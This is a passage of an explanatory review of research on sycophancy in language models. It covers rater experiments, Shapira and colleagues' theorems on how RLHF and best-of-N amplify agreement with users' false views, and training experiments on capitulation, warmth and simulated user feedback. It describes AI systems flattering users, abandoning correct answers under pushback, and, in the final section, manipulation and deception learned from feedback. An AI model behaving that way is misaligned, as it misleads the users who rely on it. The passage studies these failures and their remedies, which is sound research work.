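*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two preregistered experiments that tested whether people like being agreed with about conflicts with other people. In one, 804 participants imagined that they were the person asking for advice in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the person's side, or a version rewritten to say that the person was at fault. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

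Participants rated the AI on seven-point scales, with trust scored from 0 to 7. The table shows how much higher the sycophantic version scored, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it again | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
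| Trust in its morals | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

In relative terms, quality ratings were about 9% higher in both experiments, stated willingness to return was 13% higher, and trust was 6% to 9% higher. These differences are moderate, and controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed them.

This is the best of the three kinds of evidence that raters like being agreed with, especially the live experiment, where participants discussed their own conflicts. It still has a significant gap, because the alternative chatbot was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for eight rounds. Some of the difference could come from dislike of condemnation rather than fondness for praise. A third group talking to an even-handed adviser would have helped to settle this. Each participant also rated only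 one version, whereas preference data usually record a choice between two replies side by side. A person who sees both might notice the flattery and discount it, or might prefer it even more strongly.

The experiments also show that the three reasons can overlap. After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. A rater whom the reply has just persuaded will sincerely judge it accurate, so when the two share a mistake, the reply may have caused it. Participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one. Asking raters to be honest would not remove this kind of bias, because they already think they are being honest.

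### Advice in existing preference data

Those experiments measured ratings that the researchers collected for the purpose. The *ELEPHANT* study of social sycophancy looked for a similar pattern in datasets that developers can already use for training. Its published version scores validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing by comparing a model with people who answered the same requests:

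score = average over prompts of (s for the model − s for the human reply),

where s is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. GPT-4o assigns the labels. On 450 examples that three annotators also labelled, it matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on each measure.

In the 2025 version of the study, Cheng and colleagues applied an earlier set of these measures to preference data. They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets, 946 of them in PRISM, and compared the preferred replies with the rejected ones. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing or suggested ways of coping instead of action that would change the situation.

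The two behaviours that differed between preferred and rejected replies are mainly matters of wording, and the two that did not are matters of substance. A rater who picks the kinder of two replies containing the same advice has not obviously done anything wrong. Yet assistants also go along with users on substance. Cheng and colleagues report that models accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies to open-ended requests, against 60% for people. The preference data do not explain that gap. Both replies in most pairs may have accepted the framing, which would have left raters unable to choose on that basis. The statistical test also treated preferred and rejected replies as separate groups, although they came in pairs answering the same prompt. A comparison within pairs would have been more likely to detect a small difference.

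### From biased data to a trained model

Several kinds of evidence suggest that feedback can favour agreement, most clearly on advice and on misconceptions that raters find hard to judge. Training on such feedback could therefore teach a model to agree with users. The evidence does not show whether a particular assistant learned this, because a bias in raters' choices may be lost in the several steps between those choices and the model's behaviour.

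A preference for sycophancy can change between the human raters, the reward model and the trained assistant. A reward model may exaggerate a preference that raters showed only weakly, or favour something they slightly disfavoured. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, responses with a feature were slightly less preferred by humans (an average correlation of −0.12) but scored noticeably higher with a reward model (+0.36). Optimization can then fail to pass on what the reward model favours, as when selection with Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy rarer. The training prompts matter too, because if users in them seldom say anything false, the assistant has few chances to earn a reward by endorsing a falsehood.

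An assistant may also have been sycophantic before preference training. Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, before that stage could have had any effect. Yang and colleagues' *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that, in three openly documented model families, checkpoints from the end of SFT scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the versions that had also been through preference optimization. Biased preference data could still have preserved the behaviour, since a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy ought to have trained it out, but that wouldn't mean the data had taught it.

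The 2023 study tested five assistants from three companies, but the preference data and reward models it analysed all came from Anthropic. That analysis cannot establish why OpenAI's GPT-4 gave up its correct answer about rice. To show that feedback caused a model's sycophancy, researchers would have to change the feedback, keep the rest of training the same, and compare the resulting models.

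## How optimizing a biased reward increases agreement

A reward model that slightly favours agreement might make an assistant slightly or much more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the direction and size of the change in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false view, such as that Vietnam grows the most coffee, and either states it outright or implies it with a loaded question. They divide responses into those that endorse the view and those that correct it, and define a model's sycophancy as the probability that it endorses the view, averaged over many such prompts. This definition covers deference and capitulation but leaves out most social sycophancy.

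### The optimum of reward training

In the usual formulation of RLHF, training raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. For each prompt, the objective is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over responses differs from another. The number β sets the optimization pressure, with a larger β reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model is normally the SFT model, although Shapira and colleagues call it the "base policy".

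If training could set the probability of every response freely, this objective would have an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. The solution reweights responses that the starting model could already give, so a response with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward. With β = 1, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

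The effect on agreement follows in two steps. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the user's false view and 0 for one that corrects it. The new agreement rate is the starting model's average of A · exp(βr), divided by Z, which is itself the average of exp(βr). Subtracting the old agreement rate, the average of A, leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

This is Theorem 1 of the paper, with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when the responses that agree tend to have larger weights exp(βr). A reward model can reward accuracy in general and still meet that condition on a particular prompt, if the agreeing responses to that prompt score higher.

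### A worked example

With only two kinds of response, the covariance simplifies. Write p for the starting probability of agreement, m₁ for the average of exp(βr) among agreeing responses, and m₀ for the same average among correcting ones. Then, by Corollary 2,

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The same result is easier to calculate with odds:

odds of agreement after training = odds before × m₁/m₀.

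Suppose the starting model endorses a false claim in 30% of its responses, and every agreeing response scores 0.20 points above every correcting one. The starting odds of agreement are 3 to 7, or 0.43. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e^0.20, about 1.22, and agreement rises to 34%. With β = 5, the factor is about 2.72 and agreement rises to 54%. The reward model has the same small preference in both cases, and only the optimization pressure, β, differs.

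The starting rate matters as well, as the next table shows for the same reward gap.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Shapira and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks, and they conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds under moderate pressure but fails under strong pressure, because m₁/m₀ can grow large enough to outweigh a small starting rate. What counts as strong depends on the units of the reward, so β = 50 has no fixed meaning across reward models, but it is within the range of 1 to 100 that Shapira and colleagues used when they analysed reward scores.

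A model that already agrees with users nearly all the time has little room to agree more. This may be part of why Yang and colleagues, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference optimization raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a benchmark of opinions, one of their models agreed with users 91.8% of the time both before and after preference optimization. Lack of room cannot explain the comparisons in which sycophancy fell, but the formula allows for those because m₁ can be smaller than m₀.

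Benchmark averages can mislead here because p in the formula is defined for a single prompt. A model might always endorse the false claim on 30% of prompts and never on the rest. Its average would be 30%, the same as in the example, but p(1 − p) would be zero on every prompt, so optimization would change nothing. Applying the formula requires sampling many responses to each prompt to estimate its p.

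### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The gap of 0.20 comes from a mild preference among raters. The usual formula for learning a reward from raters' choices is known as the Bradley-Terry formula. Turning it around gives

difference in reward = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. If raters choose the agreeing response in 55% of pairs, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20.

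Real pairs vary, so Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They call this average B. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data, B equals the *reward tilt*, which is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones. Theorem 4 states that B and the reward tilt always have the same sign, and its proof shows that they are equal.

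A 55% preference for agreement is realistic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to label inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets. Its percentages imply that when only one of two replies agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models. The figure was 58% in hh-rlhf and 50% in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. If these preferences were uniform, β = 5 would take agreement from 30% to about 55%, 68% and 32% respectively. Labelling errors probably pull all three preferences toward 50%, and replies that differ in agreement also differ in other ways, so the figures only indicate the rough size of the bias.

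Averaging log-odds can give a different result from averaging win rates. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are about +0.4 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average across all ten is about −0.09. The tilt is therefore against agreement, even though raters prefer it in most pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing responses win almost every comparison.

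In practice raters' choices never fit the formula perfectly. Theorem 5 allows for this with a bound:

tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often the agreeing response wins a mixed pair, and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point subtracts 0.11 from B, so a B of 0.20 still guarantees a positive tilt. An error of two points subtracts 0.22, and the guarantee is gone. The tilt may still be positive in that case, but the theorem no longer implies it. Shapira and colleagues also construct four responses with preferences too inconsistent for any set of scores to reproduce. There B is about 0.32, but the learned reward slightly favours correction.

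### Who supplies the preferences

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour the supportive reply out of tact, or may share the user's misconception and mistake the agreeing reply for the correct one. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They therefore conjecture that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than ratings from independent raters.

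They did not test the conjecture, and the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is suggestive at best. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of pairs where the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share where it was less agreeable. For moral claims that the labelling model judged invalid, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Across all claims, however, hh-rlhf's paid crowd-workers favoured agreeable replies slightly more than Arena's users did (10.6 points against 8.6). The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters. Testing the conjecture properly would require showing the same pairs of replies to the prompt's author and to a stranger.

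Shapira and colleagues also say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or from other models, which might avoid human raters' biases. But the formulas apply to any source of preferences, and a model's judgements can also favour sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices by Google's Gemma, which was instructed to follow a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

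Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect in training. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with judges that emphasized one of these values and others with judges that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, as one would expect if continued optimization keeps acting on a small bias in the reward. Randomly chosen values moved agreement in either direction.

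### When the tilt predicts the wrong direction

The mean reward determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak. For small β, the change in agreement is approximately β · p(1 − p) · tilt. In the 30% example with β = 1, this gives a rise of 4.2 points, close to the exact 4.4. As β grows, the exponential weights increasingly emphasize the highest-scoring responses, and typical ones matter less.

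Shapira and colleagues show with a constructed example that this can reverse the outcome. In it, every agreeing response scores 1, while 5% of correcting responses score 3 and the rest score 0. The tilt favours agreement because correcting responses average only 0.15. Agreement starts at 30%. It rises to 37% with β = 1 but falls to 13% with β = 2, because training then makes the few high-scoring corrections common.

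Training can also increase agreement when the mean tilt is against it. In the earlier case of nine ordinary agreeing responses and one terrible one, the mean tilt was slightly against agreement, but agreement falls only if β is below about 0.1. With β = 1, it rises from 30% to 37%. The terrible response lowers the mean, but training mostly discards it and keeps the other agreeing responses, which score a little above the corrections.

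The two reversals mean that finding that a reward model favors honesty on average is not enough to show that hard optimization against it is safe. They are not evidence about how often real rewards behave like this.

### Selecting responses without training

Best-of-N sampling applies pressure to the same reward and leaves the model alone. Its effect has an exact formula (Theorem 3):

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

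where U is a response's rank by reward, expressed as the share of the model's responses that score no higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.002 points counts for as much as a lead of 2.

If every agreeing response again outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 sampling from the model that agrees 30% of the time returns a correction only when all four samples are corrections. This happens with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so agreement rises to about 76%. The raters behind this reward model preferred agreement in just 55% of pairs, but selection favors it in every pair that contains one response of each kind, because it always takes the higher score.

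That case is extreme, because rewards also depend on clarity, detail and other qualities, so the scores of agreeing and correcting responses normally overlap. If a random agreeing response outscores a random correcting one only 55% of the time, best-of-2 raises agreement from 30% to 32%, compared with 51% if every agreeing response outscored every correcting one.

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on question-answering prompts from Sharma and colleagues' work, in which a user tentatively suggests an answer or objects to the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they had a model generate 64 responses with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly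 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected with "Are you sure?"

Besides agreeing more, a model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and hedges less, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which is not a misconception. The 30–40% is therefore a rough estimate for small, public reward models, and it could be higher or lower for the larger private ones that companies use.

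They next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a separate model's own responses. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. Because Theorem 3 is exact, some pattern like this would have been certain if they had measured the tilt on the same responses. They instead measured it on responses written to instructions, so the experiment shows that the tilt carried over to responses another model gave without those instructions.

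The negative group is larger, so the theory does not predict that RLHF always makes a model more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, interprets the result the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced deference and mimicry, which the theory would also predict if that reward model favoured correction on most of those prompts.

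Shapira and colleagues also compared the second model with a version trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Over the full set of prompts, the PPO version was more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N result. Negative tilts outnumbered positive ones, so from the count alone we would expect sycophancy to fall. Larger tilts on the positive prompts could explain the rise, but so could features of the PPO run that the theory leaves out. Unlike real training, the theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum.

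### What selection implies about learned optimizers

Best-of-N selects among a network's answers without changing its weights. In the example, selection raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 76%. Because the network is unchanged, the increase cannot come from a goal or search procedure that optimization created inside it, so sycophancy can increase without a learned optimizer.

The selector in this arrangement is an optimizer. It compares candidate responses and picks the one that scores best on an explicit measure, which is search in the sense Hubinger and colleagues use. But it is not a mesa-optimizer, because an engineer wrote it and it sits outside the network.

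A toy model shows that training, and not only selection, can produce sycophancy without a mesa-optimizer. The model has a single adjustable number, θ. It endorses the claim about Vietnam with probability σ(θ) and otherwise corrects it. It begins at θ = −0.85, which gives 30% agreement. With a tilt of 0.20 and β = 5, the RLHF objective is highest at θ = 0.15, which gives 54%. Training makes the model considerably more sycophantic by changing that one number, and a model this simple cannot run an internal search.

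The toy model cannot show how a tendency learned on some prompts would spread to the millions that a chat assistant never saw in training, which is a fair objection to treating it as a picture of a real assistant. The objection is weaker against the claim that sycophancy can arise without an internal optimizer, because a simple association would also spread. A network that learned to favour whatever answer the user mentions would agree more on unfamiliar prompts too, without predicting anybody's approval.

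The formula for π\* specifies how often a model gives each response, but not how the network produces them. Learned habits could result in those probabilities, and so could an internal search for responses that win approval, so none of this shows that trained models lack an internal optimizer. Strong optimization over very varied conversations might even favour search, for the reasons given in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

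The argument also explains only the increase in agreement. The model in the example agreed with a false claim 30% of the time before any reward was applied, and the theory takes that rate as given. If an internal optimizer caused that initial 30%, best-of-N would amplify its effects just as it would amplify a habit.

### The smallest correction

If the reward favours agreement, developers can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the least disruptive change that stops training from raising agreement. Among all models that endorse the user's false view no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that standard training reaches it with the reward

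r(x, y) − λ · A,

applied only to prompts where the user is wrong. The penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)).

In the worked example, agreeing responses score 0.20 more than correcting ones, so m₁/m₀ = e^(0.20β) and λ is 0.20 for every β. Subtracting λ from the reward for agreeing responses makes the two groups' rewards equal, so agreement stays at 30%. Without this penalty, RLHF with β = 5 would raise it to 54%. When rewards vary within the groups, λ depends on β. In the case with a few outstanding corrections, λ is about 0.33 for β = 1 and zero for β = 2, because at β = 2 training lowers agreement even without a penalty.

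The correction is minimal in that the penalty is the same for all agreeing responses to a prompt, so it does not change their order. If the reward model has taught the assistant to prefer clear answers to muddled ones, the assistant keeps that preference both among agreeing responses and among the others. The correction also leaves the initial rate of agreement in place, so a model that began by endorsing 30% of false claims can still do so. Reducing that figure would require a larger penalty or different training before RLHF.

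Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong, chosen so that average agreement does not rise. Agreement may still increase on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when a response endorses a view by what it leaves out. A model trained with the penalty may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so someone has to know which users are wrong, which is feasible for trivia with an answer key. But where raters share a misconception, labelers could make the same mistakes that biased the reward, and the penalty would then be missing from the prompts where it is most needed.

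Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is optimal but did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how much of RLHF's other benefit survives such a penalty, and whether the minimal version preserves more of it than a cruder one.

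## Experiments that change the training feedback

In several experiments, researchers altered the training data or the reward and then measured sycophancy. The earliest experiments aimed to reduce it, while later ones mostly increased it, sometimes by methods with no obvious connection to agreement.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, first measured deference in Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM models. PaLM is a family of base models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM is the same family after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. The questions covered politics, philosophy and language research, and had no correct answer. Each prompt opened with a short biography that revealed the user's view. Without the biography, the models did not strongly prefer the answers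 that matched that view.

Larger models agreed with the user more often. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased matching answers by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion increased them by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning also increased matching answers at every size, by 26.0% for the smallest model. Instruction tuning doesn't use raters' preferences, so they can't explain this increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data didn't distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions. They had no clear explanation for the effect of size, though larger models may be better at working out which option fits the biography.

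A second test used 2,500 clearly wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected almost all of them. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too.

The remedy was another round of fine-tuning on synthetic examples. Each contained a claim built from a public dataset, for instance that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. An imaginary professor agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and the target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so a model could not learn the answers by following the professor. For each model, Wei and colleagues also removed the claims it had judged wrongly when no opinion was present. A model that cannot tell true claims from false ones has no pattern to learn in the target answers, and may end up agreeing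 or disagreeing at random.

After 1,000 training steps, the models matched the user's opinion less often, by 4.7% to 10.0% depending on the model. The larger models now scored close to 100% on the sums even when the professor endorsed the error. The 8-billion-parameter model instead agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it had only guessed at the claims in training. Removing the claims a model did not know also mattered for larger models. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums when trained without that step.

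Extra training of any kind might have changed these models, but Wei and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic examples in the mixture. A higher share almost always meant less deference on the opinion questions, which suggests that the examples themselves caused the change. The test with sums is less convincing than it looks because every sum was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have passed. However, the training data mixed true and false claims, so it did not encourage models to disagree with everything. The reductions were largest on tests whose wording resembled the training examples, and training beyond 1,000 steps gradually brought back some of the deference.

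### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

Wei and colleagues changed the examples that a model imitates. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the reward instead. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, to recognise sycophantic replies, using just under 400 labelled examples. The probe gives each reply a score S, and the adjusted reward is

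R − λS,

where R is the original reward. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did across different replies to the same prompt. They did not want to penalize agreement with true statements, so in the training questions that had a correct answer they labelled a reply as sycophantic only if it repeated the user's mistake.

In the test, a model commented on each poem three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The sycophancy score was how often this was true when the user liked the poem, minus how often it was true when the user disliked it. A model whose comments didn't depend on the user's opinion would score about zero.

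Papadatos and Freedman applied best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to comments from the model OpenChat-3.5. When they scored the comments with UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mix of human and synthetic preferences, a larger N made the selected comments more sycophantic. When they added a penalty for sycophancy to the score, a larger N made the selected comments less sycophantic. Only the scoring differed, so this is good evidence that the reward was responsible for the difference.

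A second reward model, Starling-RM, behaved differently from UltraRM. Best-of-N selection by its original reward already reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Yet Starling-LM, which developers had made by training OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. That comparison used only 100 poems and the difference was small, but it is a reason to be careful about using best-of-N to predict the effects of reinforcement learning. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human raters' bias because its training preferences were all synthetic, or that it was too small to learn to reward sycophancy.

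The probe's training examples included feedback on other poems, so this was a fairly easy test. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the selected comments became worse in other ways and left that trade-off to future work.

### Capitulation from data that contains none

About half of OLMo 3's preference data comes from a method called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected reply. Nobody compares the replies, because the method relies on the large model usually writing the better one. The developers were not trying to make a model more or less sycophantic when they assembled the preference data.

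Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how this data affects capitulation in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways without naming another answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched away from its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. The rate varied greatly with the form of the objection. One objection never produced a switch before or after DPO, which suggests that asking twice does not by itself make these models change their answers. Another produced switches 65% of the time before DPO and 92% after.

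Training the SFT model on the delta-learning half alone raised capitulation to 38.1%. The other half, in which GPT-4.1 had judged replies from 23 models, raised it only to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues then kept the delta-learning prompts but had different pairs of models write the replies. Capitulation again started at 12.5%. The table shows some of the results, with each reply-writing model's own capitulation rate in brackets.

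| Writer of the chosen replies | Writer of the rejected replies | Capitulation after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

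Swapping the labels on the original pair, while keeping the prompts and replies the same, almost eliminated capitulation. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers were too long to score. Across 15 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in capitulation among the trained models.

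Blank and colleagues conclude that the student picks up the difference in sycophancy between its teachers. The last two rows of the table don't fit this. Qwen3-14B capitulates slightly less than Qwen3-4B, so choosing its replies should have lowered the student's capitulation, but capitulation nearly doubled. In that pair the student's behaviour followed the teachers' size, while in the OLMo-2 pair it followed their sycophancy. Larger models in the study were often also more sycophantic, so the effects of size and sycophancy are hard to separate. Preferring a more capable model's replies may itself increase capitulation.

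### What the trained model could have copied

Blank and colleagues found very little rewarded agreement with users in the OLMo 3 preference data, although the simplest account of sycophancy is that models copy such agreement from their training data. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a matter of fact in just 11 of those, usually by pointing out something the model missed, and both replies in the preference pair then fix the omission.

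A more general preference for agreement could also have taught the model to capitulate. To check, Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how far each reply in nearly 260,000 pairs endorsed the user's stance. About 6% of chosen replies agreed with the user, as did about 6% of rejected replies. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a claim, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Judged by its visible content, the data is good because it rewards agreeing with people when they are right.

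So the copying account fails for this model, at least in its simple form. A weaker version may survive, in which the student copies the model that wrote the chosen replies, including habits that those replies never display. Blank and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If one model writes all the chosen replies and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

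where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models would write reply y. DPO therefore pushes the student toward whatever distinguishes the first writer from the second. A change to the weights that makes the student write more like Qwen3-32B about cooking could also make it respond to objections more like Qwen3-32B. Nobody has identified the features of the replies that carry the effect, so this remains a plausible explanation and no more.

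When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model only on the chosen replies, capitulation rose to just 21.3%. Six other objectives that use both chosen and rejected replies raised it to between 32% and 45%, although some of the resulting models often failed to give a readable answer.

Filtering the training data did not reduce capitulation either. Blank and colleagues used a method that traces a behaviour to particular training examples, and removed the 60,000 pairs it ranked highest. In earlier work by others, dropping 30,000 examples with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Training on random samples of the delta-learning data suggests why filtering failed here. Capitulation rose to 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, and the pairs left after filtering seem to be enough to produce the behaviour.

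Other preference datasets are less uniform. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of the 740,000 ordinary pairs in the Tulu 2.5 dataset, favouring those whose chosen reply becomes relatively more likely when a model is instructed to be sycophantic. DPO on these pairs made five different models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with Tulu 2.5, but on the delta-learning data the selected pairs worked hardly any better than random ones.

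The OLMo 3 result complicates the use of reward tilt, though it does not contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which is about the reward for the replies being tested. A developer who estimated the tilt by counting how often raters, or their substitutes, chose the agreeing reply would have predicted less sycophancy from this data and been wrong about capitulation.

Preference optimization did not always increase capitulation. In Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose preference data came entirely from a GPT judge, capitulation fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO on the same prompts but with replies from the two Qwen models, it rose to 27.0%, so the outcome depended on the replies.

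All of these figures come from objections that name no alternative answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong option, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Blank and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their findings, which concern relative differences between models. But it limits the finding to objections that name no alternative, because the rate for the other kind had almost no room to increase. They also trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

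### Training for warmth

Training a model to use a warmer tone can have similar side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 assistant replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound like a close and supportive friend, while keeping all the facts. They then used SFT, with no preference data or reward, to train five models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

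The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an average error rate 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals. When the user added a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), the gap was 11 points, and it was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Both figures overstate the sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher on the plain questions. Only about four of the 11 points can come from a greater willingness to go along with the user.

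Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The resulting models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The warm models kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

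The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, so the training examples probably contained some social sycophancy. The examples were not supposed to contain agreement with false statements, but the models still generalized from being kind to being inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may already have associated the two, either because people often soften the truth when being kind or because earlier preference training had rewarded warmth over accuracy. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

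### Feedback from simulated users

Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones using KTO, a method that needs only good and bad labels, not paired comparisons.

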